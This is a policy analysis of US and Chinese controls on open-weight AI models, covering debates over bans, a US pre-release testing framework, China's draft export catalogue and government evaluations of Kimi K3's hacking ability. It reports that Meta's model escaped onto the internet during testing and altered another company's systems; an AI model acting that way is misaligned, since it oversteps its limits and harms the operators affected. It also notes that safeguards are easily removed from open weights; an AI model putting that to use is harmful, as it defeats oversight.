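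Both accusations concerned how Moonshot had made K3, not how someone might misuse it. The other worries in Washington weren't about misuse either. Chinese open models were winning users abroad, as Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, and American companies stood to lose business to them. A source close to the administration told Axios that the leading American labs or their allies lobbied for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The source was anonymous, so this is weak evidence about any particular company.

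Uren thought in July that the administration seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese technology companies. On 24 November it did add seven companies to the Entity List: a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six affiliates of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials had been investigating since 2024. But *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) attributes the listings to suspected diversion of AI chips to China. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek was among the seven, and there seems to be no public report that either had been listed by early December.

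### Whether a ban could work

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. American officials and commentators have raised at least four measures, most of which would fall well short of a ban.

| Measure | What it could stop | What it would leave | Position by early December 2026 |
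|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Exports of chips and other controlled items to the developer | Weights already online | Apparently not used against Moonshot or DeepSeek |
| Treasury sanctions | Business with the developer | Copies people already have | Threatened in July |
| Purchasing rules | Use by government agencies | Private use | Under discussion in August |
| Ban on hosting | Downloads and rented use through American companies | Foreign websites and private copies | A commentator's proposal |

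SiliconANGLE, citing Axios, reports that the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI labs to the Entity List in 2025, and that this would effectively have stopped American companies from using their models without a licence. The second claim seems too strong for models with published weights, because the Entity List restricts what exporters send to a listed company, and someone who downloads K3 sends Moonshot nothing. Cautious companies might still stop using the model, as JPMorgan's Hong Kong office stopped using Claude in June.

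*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that a real ban could work. MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models, but wants the government to ban any model, open or closed, that fails a safety assessment. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who makes the usual objection that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach these companies. Governments also ban guns and pirated films without expecting to eliminate them.

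K3's size partly supports this reply. Downloading its 1.56 terabytes takes about three and a half hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and few individuals have the hardware to run the model. Cutting off rented computers would therefore stop many more people from using K3 than from using a model that runs on a laptop. But the file fits on one ordinary hard drive, and the people a government most wants to stop may be the ones with their own servers. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints".

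A ban would also take away models that American cyber defenders use. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Uren opposes an outright ban partly for this reason. The Atlantic Council says American startups and scientists regularly build on open models, and it wants the government to regulate conduct instead of code.

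MacCarthy accepts that American law would have trouble reaching foreign data centres and users, and thinks the remedy is to cooperate with China on a few narrow dangers. Without that cooperation, an American ban would barely affect a foreign ministry that ran K3 on its own servers. A ministry that rented an American company's cloud might have to switch providers, and Chinese companies would welcome its business. Sharma describes their strategy as giving the weights away and selling everything around them. An American ban could therefore make some governments more dependent on China while leaving the weights in circulation.

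### The industry letter

Nvidia organised the opposition to restrictions. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 230 companies and organisations eventually signed.

The signatories argue that open weights let a business choose a cheap, specialised model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when it needs one. Customers can keep their data, adapt the model and avoid being tied to one supplier. The signatories also argue that openness improves security, because attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need comparable models, and because outside researchers can find flaws that a closed developer might miss. Relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

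They concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Their comparison with open-source software doesn't address this. Programmers can read and repair source code, but nobody can read a model's weights the same way, and releasing a corrected version doesn't remove copies of the old one. The argument about defenders is better, and the Hugging Face break-in had just provided an example.

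The signatories defend distillation as an ordinary practice. They want the government to deal with unlawful copying through narrow legal and commercial measures. They also ask it to fund computing power, datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

Most signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to almost anyone who wants to run a model and makes its own open models. Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers that models run on. Meta, Mistral and Cohere develop models, and many of the smaller companies save money by building on models made by others. Amazon had interests on both sides, since it also invests in Anthropic.

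OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology site Techdirt, reports that coverage focused on their absence and that OpenAI and Google signed a few days later. Both had published some open weights, while Anthropic had published none and did not sign. A free model as good as K3 threatens Anthropic's main business more directly than it threatens a company that also sells chips, advertising or cloud computing.

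After critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever asking for one. According to the summary of his statement in dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported compulsory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Masnick was not persuaded and accused the company of wanting to ban whatever makes open models good. Amodei's position would suit Anthropic commercially, but that doesn't make it insincere, and the tests would apply to Anthropic too.

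The letter's signatories use the language of sovereignty to argue that businesses and public institutions in the United States should control their own AI. A few foreign companies signed it, including Mistral, SAP and Siemens, but no governments did. The text does not mention foreign governments or China.

### Testing for closed models

The government was meanwhile setting up a new system for testing frontier models before release. President Trump had ordered it on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces. Officials had 60 days to design a process with three parts:

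1. A classified benchmark measures how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

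The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. It does not mention open weights. Coverage depends on a model's hacking ability, so an open model could qualify as easily as a closed one.

In practice the process soon became less voluntary, which made an exemption valuable. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Fable and Mythos. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amounted to licensing. The Center is a liberal critic of the administration, but industry executives also told the Wall Street Journal that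 skipping the review would be risky.

On 4 August officials discussed the finished framework with technology companies. They did not publish it, so everything known about it comes from people who saw it or heard about it. Axios reported that the framework applies to a model only if its weights are private, its abilities are state of the art and it could endanger national security. During the review, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and keep detailed logs. The framework excludes open models and includes a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release.

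Reports differ on which open models are exempt. Ramkumar (2026), in the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, describes the exemption as covering those made by American companies. Bloomberg, as cited by SmarterX, reported that Chinese open models appeared to be exempt as well. The difference has little practical effect, because a voluntary system works only on companies that want Washington's goodwill. As a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), "China doesn't care about that." The same article reports that limits on using Chinese models were being negotiated separately.

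Meta's plans show how the line between open and closed works. MacCarthy reports that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If both were state of the art, the framework would cover the first and exempt the second. (Ramkumar's sources thought Meta might not meet the standard with either.)

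Every open model is closed until its developer uploads the weights, and K3 was available only as a hosted service for its first eleven days. An exemption that applies before release must therefore depend on the developer's promise to publish the weights. The public reports do not cover what happens if a developer skips the review and then does not publish them.

### Whether the exemption will last

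Officials left open the possibility of ending the exemption. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported a day after the meeting that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models, and quoted people who called the framework "evolving". Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, added that open models might have to undergo review later if their capabilities advanced sharply.

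The 2025 control on weights set a threshold in training operations, although it exempted published models above it. The August exemption of open models from testing has no published threshold or expiry date that would end it automatically, so someone in government would have to notice that an open model had become dangerous and decide to act. If the reported wording is accurate, they would have to do so before the developer released the weights, because the framework does not restrict open models after release.

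The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. Conner also asked whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Members of Congress had introduced two bills on frontier models, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and several senators had written to the administration for details. By early December there was no public sign that the administration had extended the reviews to open models.

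### Who wanted the exemption

The strongest evidence is for the influence of domestic business. Nvidia staff took part in the meetings about the framework, and Huang had met both Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new lobby group for smaller companies.

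However, the exemption is not quite what the companies had publicly asked for. Their campaign mainly opposed restrictions on Chinese open models. The letter's signatories did not object to testing, and even praised openness for allowing "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". Perhaps Nvidia asked for more in private, or officials offered it to end the argument. The meetings show only that the company had access.

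Officials may also have exempted open models because they thought them too weak to worry about, but weak models did not need an exemption. Open models did not yet match the best American products, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The framework covers only state-of-the-art models, so it would have left out weaker ones anyway. The exemption matters only for an open model that does reach the frontier, or for developers and investors who want to be sure that Washington will leave them alone.

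That assurance would also help the United States compete with China. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration wanted more American open models after the fuss over Chinese ones. A writer for Just Security argues that shutting down open-weight development in the United States would probably not slow China, and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Brookings calls policies that impede American open models the greatest single potential threat to the country's lead in AI. After what happened in June, foreign ministries might also be wary of an American model whose release Washington had to approve.

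If US officials exempted American open models from testing partly to win users who might otherwise choose Kimi K3, foreign demand would be an indirect cause of the exemption. That motive is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from commentators, not from the officials who wrote the framework. The decision not to blacklist DeepSeek is not evidence of this motive, because the reported reason for it was relations with Beijing.

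There is no sign that foreign governments asked for the exemption. In August it was still unclear whether any of them would count as trusted partners and get early access to the best closed models. When Axios asked about this, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

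## China's draft export controls on large models

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls that would require Chinese companies to get a licence before exporting the technology behind their largest and best models. The American debate over open weights had assumed that these companies would keep publishing their weights. They can for now, because the draft exempts models whose weights are already public and the government promises almost automatic licences for new open releases. But officials would learn of each major release in advance and have a procedure for stopping it.

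### How much of the world uses Chinese weights

There seems to be no reliable figure for China's share of open-weight use abroad. The closest substitute is traffic on OpenRouter, an American service through which developers send requests to models from many companies. People's Daily (人民日报) reports in *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) that Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text) there between 9 and 15 November, putting China first for the 29th week in a row. Chinese companies made all five of the most-used models in one weekly ranking from the summer, according to ITHome's *中国AI大模型领跑全球榜单* (2026).

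These rankings leave out companies that run models on their own machines, as well as most traffic to closed American models. Because they measure hosted use, they also count people who never download the weights.

Download counts are more relevant but harder to interpret. China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide. The published total does not separate foreign downloads from Chinese ones, and a program that fetches the same file every night can add hundreds to it. A product manager at Xiaomi, whose model led the summer ranking, said the people downloading it were mostly independent developers, startups of three to five people and small companies building coding tools.

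Governments rely on Chinese models less than these developers do, because national projects have built on Meta's Llama far more often than on Alibaba's Qwen. But Meta has since kept the weights of a leading model private, so China is more important to governments as a future supplier than it was for those projects.

### Xi's speech and the new organisation

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". This was part of the first of four principles in the speech, and the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability" (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Chinese leaders have paired development with security in this way since at least 2014, and the country's rules on generative AI do the same.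 Some observers thought Xi's remark on openness settled China's policy, but Webster concluded in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance development and security.

There were other signs that Beijing was thinking about controls. Nine days before the speech, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported warnings from policy analysts that regulation might soon change because models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were catching up with the frontier. Five days after the speech, *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) said Beijing was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs.

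China was also promoting the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body it had first proposed in 2025. In October the Commerce Ministry promised to ease export terms for technology that members needed for training, technology sharing and writing common rules. It gave no details. If the promise extends to restricted models, a member government might receive weights that Moonshot or Alibaba had never published. It would have a copy that nobody else could switch off, but it would need Beijing's consent again for the next version.

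### What Announcement No. 48 would control

China's main instrument for controlling model exports is its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, a note on an earlier revision, explains that companies may not export prohibited technologies at all and need a licence for restricted ones. They can export unlisted technologies without a licence but must register the contract.

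The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) issued Announcement No. 48 jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology. The draft would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, and the rest concern solar panels and biomedicine.

The technical thresholds are in an annex. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, reports that the core technology of a large model becomes restricted if the model meets any one of three tests:

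- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The second and third tests catch some models that the first would miss. Suppose a company trains a model on 40 trillion tokens, and the model has 3 trillion weights but uses only 100 billion of them for each token. At six operations per active weight for each token, the training takes 6 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^25 operations, about a quarter of the threshold. The American rule of January 2025 would not have covered this model, but the Chinese draft would restrict it because of its size. The draft would also restrict a smaller model that needed even less computing power if it ranked in the top ten.

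The ranking test has its own problem because rankings disagree. Kimi K3 came first, second or third depending on the ranking. An exporter whose model ranked around tenth would need to know which ranking officials used and on what date. The ranking test adjusts automatically as better models appear anywhere in the world, whereas the other two tests stay fixed until officials amend them. The Commerce Ministry says it will remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated.

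Rong applies the tests to four Chinese models:

| Model | Test it meets | Weights public | Restricted under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Size | Yes | No |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Size | Yes, in its open version | Not the open version |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Top ten, though it has only 1.6 trillion weights | Yes | No |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Size | No | Yes |

Three of them are exempt because the announcement excludes technology that has already entered the public domain "through open-sourcing, publishing academic papers" or similar means.

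The draft would ban exports of some AI technologies outright. One entry covers large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and another covers high-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or central functions of government. Few companies would publish either. A third covers technology that uses AI to generate and vary malicious code, presumably to evade detection. Technology that helps people find software flaws would be restricted but not banned.

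The ban on malicious-code technology could cause trouble for open models, because any model that is good at programming can write some harmful programs. Even a small Claude model did so when Anthropic repeated Amazon's tests. The ministry probably has specialised tools in mind, but it has not said in its published explanations whether the ban covers a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills. If officials treated such a model as malicious-code technology, its developer could not export it under any licence, even an automatic one.

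### Hosted access stays free

A ministry spokesperson described how the rules would apply to AI companies in CCTV News's (央视新闻) *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of answers published the same day. The basic question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. For a model that meets one of the three tests, the answers work out as follows:

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
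|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Not covered |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | Not covered |
| Weights on the developer's own cloud abroad | Covered, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Weights installed for a customer abroad | Covered, licence needed |
| First publication of the weights | Covered, automatic licence |
| Weights that are already public | Not covered |

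This is nearly the reverse of the American order of June 2026, which restricted hosted access. China's rule would let its companies keep selling access by the token. Foreign customers would be no safer from a cut-off, because the developer would still hold the weights and the Chinese government has many other ways to pressure a company in Beijing.

The fourth row matters most to a government that wants a private installation on its own premises. Under the draft, a Chinese company would need a full licence to install an unpublished top-ten model in an Indonesian ministry, for example. If the company published the model first, the ministry could download it without anyone's permission. Licensing gives the buyer a reason to prefer the public version, as it did with encryption in the 1990s, and here it also gives the seller a reason to publish.

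### What Kimi K3's successor would need

Suppose Moonshot has finished but not yet released a model with 3 trillion weights. The model meets the size test, so its technology is restricted. Moonshot can still offer it to foreigners through its own website and API, as it first did with K3.

Moonshot would need a licence to publish the successor's weights after the final catalogue takes effect. K3 is exempt because it was already public when the draft appeared, but the successor won't be public until Moonshot uploads it, so the exemption can't cover the upload. The Dutch judges in the bird flu case reasoned the same way about an unpublished paper. The spokesperson promised that licences for open-source AI releases would be automatic, which should "basically" let a company export as soon as it files.

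Until then, an interim rule applies, and it is less clear. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. The duty covers exports that were already under way but not complete. It applies when a company:

1. transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad;
2. licenses Chinese technology for use abroad;
3. comes under foreign ownership or control;
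4. receives an explicit instruction from the ministry to register.

An open-source licence seems to fit the second case because it lets anyone use the model, including people abroad. But companies that register must name the recipient, the destination country and the expected price. Moonshot could not name the recipients of a public upload, and the price would be zero. The rule seems to have been written for contracts between two companies. The spokesperson told exporters to judge for themselves whether the rule applied to them.

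Two releases soon tested the arrangement. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download by 22 October, within a week of the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). In November, Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a real successor to K3. People's Daily calls it the largest open model in the world, so it must be at least as big as K3 and well above the size threshold. The newspaper celebrated the release without mentioning registration. Perhaps Moonshot registered quietly, or perhaps neither the company nor the ministry thought an upload required it.

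The text is therefore a better guide to the future than to the present, and even the future depends on how officials apply the word "automatic". American programmers who post non-standard encryption code only have to notify the government, whereas a Chinese developer would have to apply for a licence and wait for it, however briefly. The ministry could delay or refuse a single application without changing the rule, and few people outside the company would know.

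Beijing could also enforce a refusal to grant a licence because, unlike Washington, it has authority over both Moonshot and the unpublished weights. But it has not linked the licence to a safety test. Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's answers mention testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release.

### Why Beijing wants the controls

The ministry first described the revision as routine. It has updated the catalogue several times since 2001, and it said that this change was not aimed at any particular country and followed the practice of other major economies. State media went further, and China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) called the draft "a clear signal of the country's resolve to safeguard national security" and protect its core technologies.

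For AI, the ministry cited the danger of losing control of the technology. The spokesperson said terrorists or other hostile groups could use tools that generate malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, defence systems and government networks, and could threaten other countries as well as China. American officials said much the same about Fable 5 in June. This concern explains the entries on hacking better than it explains the three tests for large models, because a model's size or rank does not show whether it is dangerous.

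The aim of protecting Chinese technology from foreign buyers better explains the rest of the draft. Rong traces it partly to Manus, a company that developed a popular AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy Manus for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus said in August that the deal was off. The first three registration cases (selling technology, licensing it and coming under foreign control) fit this episode much better than they fit a developer uploading weights. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also spoke of preventing core technologies from leaving the country. They said China now exports technology as well as importing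 it, and needs rules that reflect this.

The draft's thresholds for AI agents would also cover commercial products that Chinese companies hope to sell. According to Rong, one threshold would restrict technology that can divide a job into a chain of at least 20 steps with high accuracy, and another would restrict systems that coordinate 60 or more agents at once. Rong expects the rules to affect agent software from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai) if the companies transfer it abroad.

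The draft exempts open weights, even though publishing them gives the technology to everyone, so keeping technology in China cannot be its only aim. The ministry's reason for the exemption is that it wants an open-source ecosystem and wants AI to spread to developing countries. Chinese experts quoted by ITHome give a more commercial explanation, saying that companies accept the cost of training an open model in return for long-term influence, and earn money from cloud services, fine-tuning and support. Foreign users therefore play a more visible part in this exemption than in any of the American ones. The Chinese government wants their loyalty, and to get it, openly says it will make exports easier. But there is no evidence that foreign governments asked for the exemption, which also helps Chinese companies that build on each other's models.

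Foreign commentators mostly read the draft as a warning. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is not stopping the outflow of models now "but is making clear that it can". Thorbecke thinks stopping it would hurt foreign startups and research institutions even more than the Chinese AI industry. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the proposal in the context of China's rivalry with the US. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) focuses on Chinese companies expanding abroad, which would face clearer restrictions.

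These readings are compatible. The draft's details mostly concern company sales and private transfers, as DIGITIMES suggests, but it would also create the licence that Thorbecke worries about. If China had only wanted to stop another Manus, it could have excluded open publication from the controls, as the United States did. Instead, it included open publication and promised not to obstruct it.

### After the comment period

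The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. By early December there was no public sign of a final catalogue, a date for one or a summary of the comments, so the registration duty was still in force.

Official media had not turned against open weights. Six days after the deadline, People's Daily praised them for letting companies keep sensitive data on their own servers and for giving developing countries cheap access to advanced abilities. It cited Singapore's SEA-LION, which builds on Qwen, as an example of how Chinese models benefit people abroad. A party newspaper would be unlikely to publish this if the leadership were about to end open releases, but the article is weak evidence of what the leadership will want once an open model can do what Mythos does.

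A US rule on advanced chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries could also shrink the supply. The Commerce Department issued it on 19 November. Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026) explains that foreign data centres now need a licence to give a company based in China more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide, with a grace period until around February 2027. By one estimate that Huxiu cites, Chinese companies could use the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia.

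Moonshot is badly exposed to the American rule. It had stopped accepting new subscribers after K3's launch because it was short of chips, and it has reportedly given up a $150 million lease in Indonesia. DeepSeek, by contrast, has kept its training in China and used about a thousand of Huawei's Ascend chips for the later stages of training V4-Pro. Meituan, a delivery company, has trained a model with a trillion weights entirely on Chinese chips. The rule may therefore delay the largest Chinese open models without stopping them, possibly before Beijing refuses any export licences.

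### What governments could lose

The Chinese controls would barely affect most national AI programmes, which usually adapt models far smaller than 2 trillion weights. A model below that size would be restricted only if it reached the top ten or took an extraordinary amount of training. Otherwise, its developer could keep exporting it freely, whether or not it was published.

Private arrangements, such as Kazakhstan's reported use of an unpublished model from 01.AI, are more vulnerable. The draft would not affect such deals for models of the size and quality of most national models, but a government that wanted one for a frontier model would need a Chinese licence, which Beijing could refuse for political reasons.

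Governments that want the best available open model, particularly for cyber defence, are also at risk. If China stopped issuing licences, a ministry that had downloaded K3 could keep using it, but the model would fall further behind every few months as attackers and better-connected governments moved to newer ones. The ministry would have time to find another supplier, but in late 2026 few, if any, others publish weights at the same level. South Korea's plan to build a model roughly as good as the best free ones looks less wasteful than it did before October.

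## What the exemptions imply for dangerous capabilities

The American and Chinese exemptions largely let developers decide whether anyone in the world can get a copy of a near-frontier model. Supporters often compare this to the lifting of encryption controls. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, treats open-weight models like open-source encryption software. Its test is whether restricting one provider controls a capability or "only controls who can use it easily". The encryption controls of the 1990s mostly affected who could use encryption easily, though they also slowed the spread of strong encryption for years. If weights are like encryption programs, controls on them will probably fail too.

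### Where the encryption comparison breaks down

A skilled programmer can implement a cipher from a written description. But a description of an AI model is not enough to reproduce it, because the weights come only from training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. A thousand of the newest chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, would take 67 days to do that, not counting failed attempts. A company or a rich state can afford this, but the volunteers who rebuilt PGP from a printed book could not have.

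However, matching a frontier model takes less computing power than developing it first. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, though it calls the figure speculative. Less than six months later, K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's scale of general ability, apparently with under a tenth of the computing power. A government that keeps one company's weights closed therefore gains only a little time.

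Running a large model also takes far more hardware than running PGP, which worked on a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits, or half a byte, each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. A common type of AI processor, or accelerator, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes at least 18 of them. The model needs more memory for the text it is working on, and the file that Moonshot published is slightly bigger than 1.4 terabytes.

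Few criminals own 18 accelerators, but they can rent some or pay a company that already runs the model. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Renting does, however, leave records with a company that might notice the abuse.

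Smaller models remove that obstacle too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. If this still holds, a model with roughly K3's general ability could run on a gaming computer in 2027.

Encryption also differs from dangerous AI capabilities in that it mainly protects the people who use it. Criminals can use it to hide, but it does not help them find a way into a hospital's network. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and whichever group acts faster gains more.

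Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts this with a reply from a critic, Papadatos, that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. An Epoch experiment from October 2026 supports Papadatos. Firefox's developers had published fixes to the browser's code but had not yet delivered them to users in an update. GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders in biology are likely to be even slower, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a browser update.

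Foreign availability is much more limited for open-weight models than it was for encryption. By 1999, buyers could choose among 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. In late 2026, a buyer who wants an open-weight model near the frontier depends on a handful of developers, nearly all of them Chinese. The Chinese government could cut off most of that supply, which no single government could have done with encryption.

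Availability also varies by capability. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the June order against Anthropic was hard to sustain because comparable capabilities existed elsewhere. Cody is right about the flaws found in Amazon's test, which other models, including an open-weight one, could also find, but wrong about the most advanced hacking abilities, which tests in July found only in closed models.

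Whether weights are speech is unsettled. American judges protected encryption source code because programmers read it to learn from each other. Nobody reads weights that way, so they look more like object code, whose status the Bernstein ruling left open. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also finds the answer unclear but thinks any licensing system for weights should have First Amendment protections regardless. Those protections would probably include firm deadlines, limits on officials' discretion and a proper appeal to a court, since the judges found these missing from the encryption rules. Foreign customers might welcome them too, having seen a letter from the Commerce Secretary take effect in one evening.

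The comparison with encryption is therefore strongest for weights that are already public, because nobody can recall the copies. It applies much less to the months before publication, when only one company has them and few others could make an equivalent.

### How far behind open models are

Keeping the strongest models closed gives the rest of the world time to prepare, but only until an open model catches up. Epoch AI estimated this capability lag in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model released by then and found the last date on which no model had been better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months.

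The estimated lag depends heavily on what "no better" means. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the results, and treated an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months.

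Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scored 153.5, so by score alone K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the margins of error overlap heavily. Under the 5 percent rule, K2.6 could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro or even with a newer model, which would shorten the lag.

Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones. The leading closed developers also have unreleased models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a much longer lag on tests whose questions are secret.

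Government testers get similar results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model's general ability with that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability with that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

| Who measured it | Ability | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
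| CAISI | General | June 2026 | 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | Undated | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | Undated | 8 to 10 months |

The measures use different tests, so the October figure does not prove that the lag in hacking has grown since the summer. Epoch based the figure on GLM-5.3, which was then the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability. A lag of six to seven months from mid-October goes back to March or April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the figure does not show whether open models had matched the jump in hacking ability that worried governments that spring.

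### What the testers found in Kimi K3

A more direct test came on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published K3's weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by two government institutes, tested the model on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 had to turn each flaw into as powerful an attack as possible. It scored 32 percent, and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which attackers can run any code on the victim's machine. The strongest models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

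The institutes also tested K3 on the simulated 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete in April. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But within four months of Mythos Preview's success, the open-weight K3 had finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general sale, had finished it in three of ten.

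The simulated network was an easy target, with no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the end. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. They call the results preliminary, and they base their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability only on the Chrome test.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without stating a malicious purpose. Such differences matter less for open-weight models because people who have the weights can remove the refusals.

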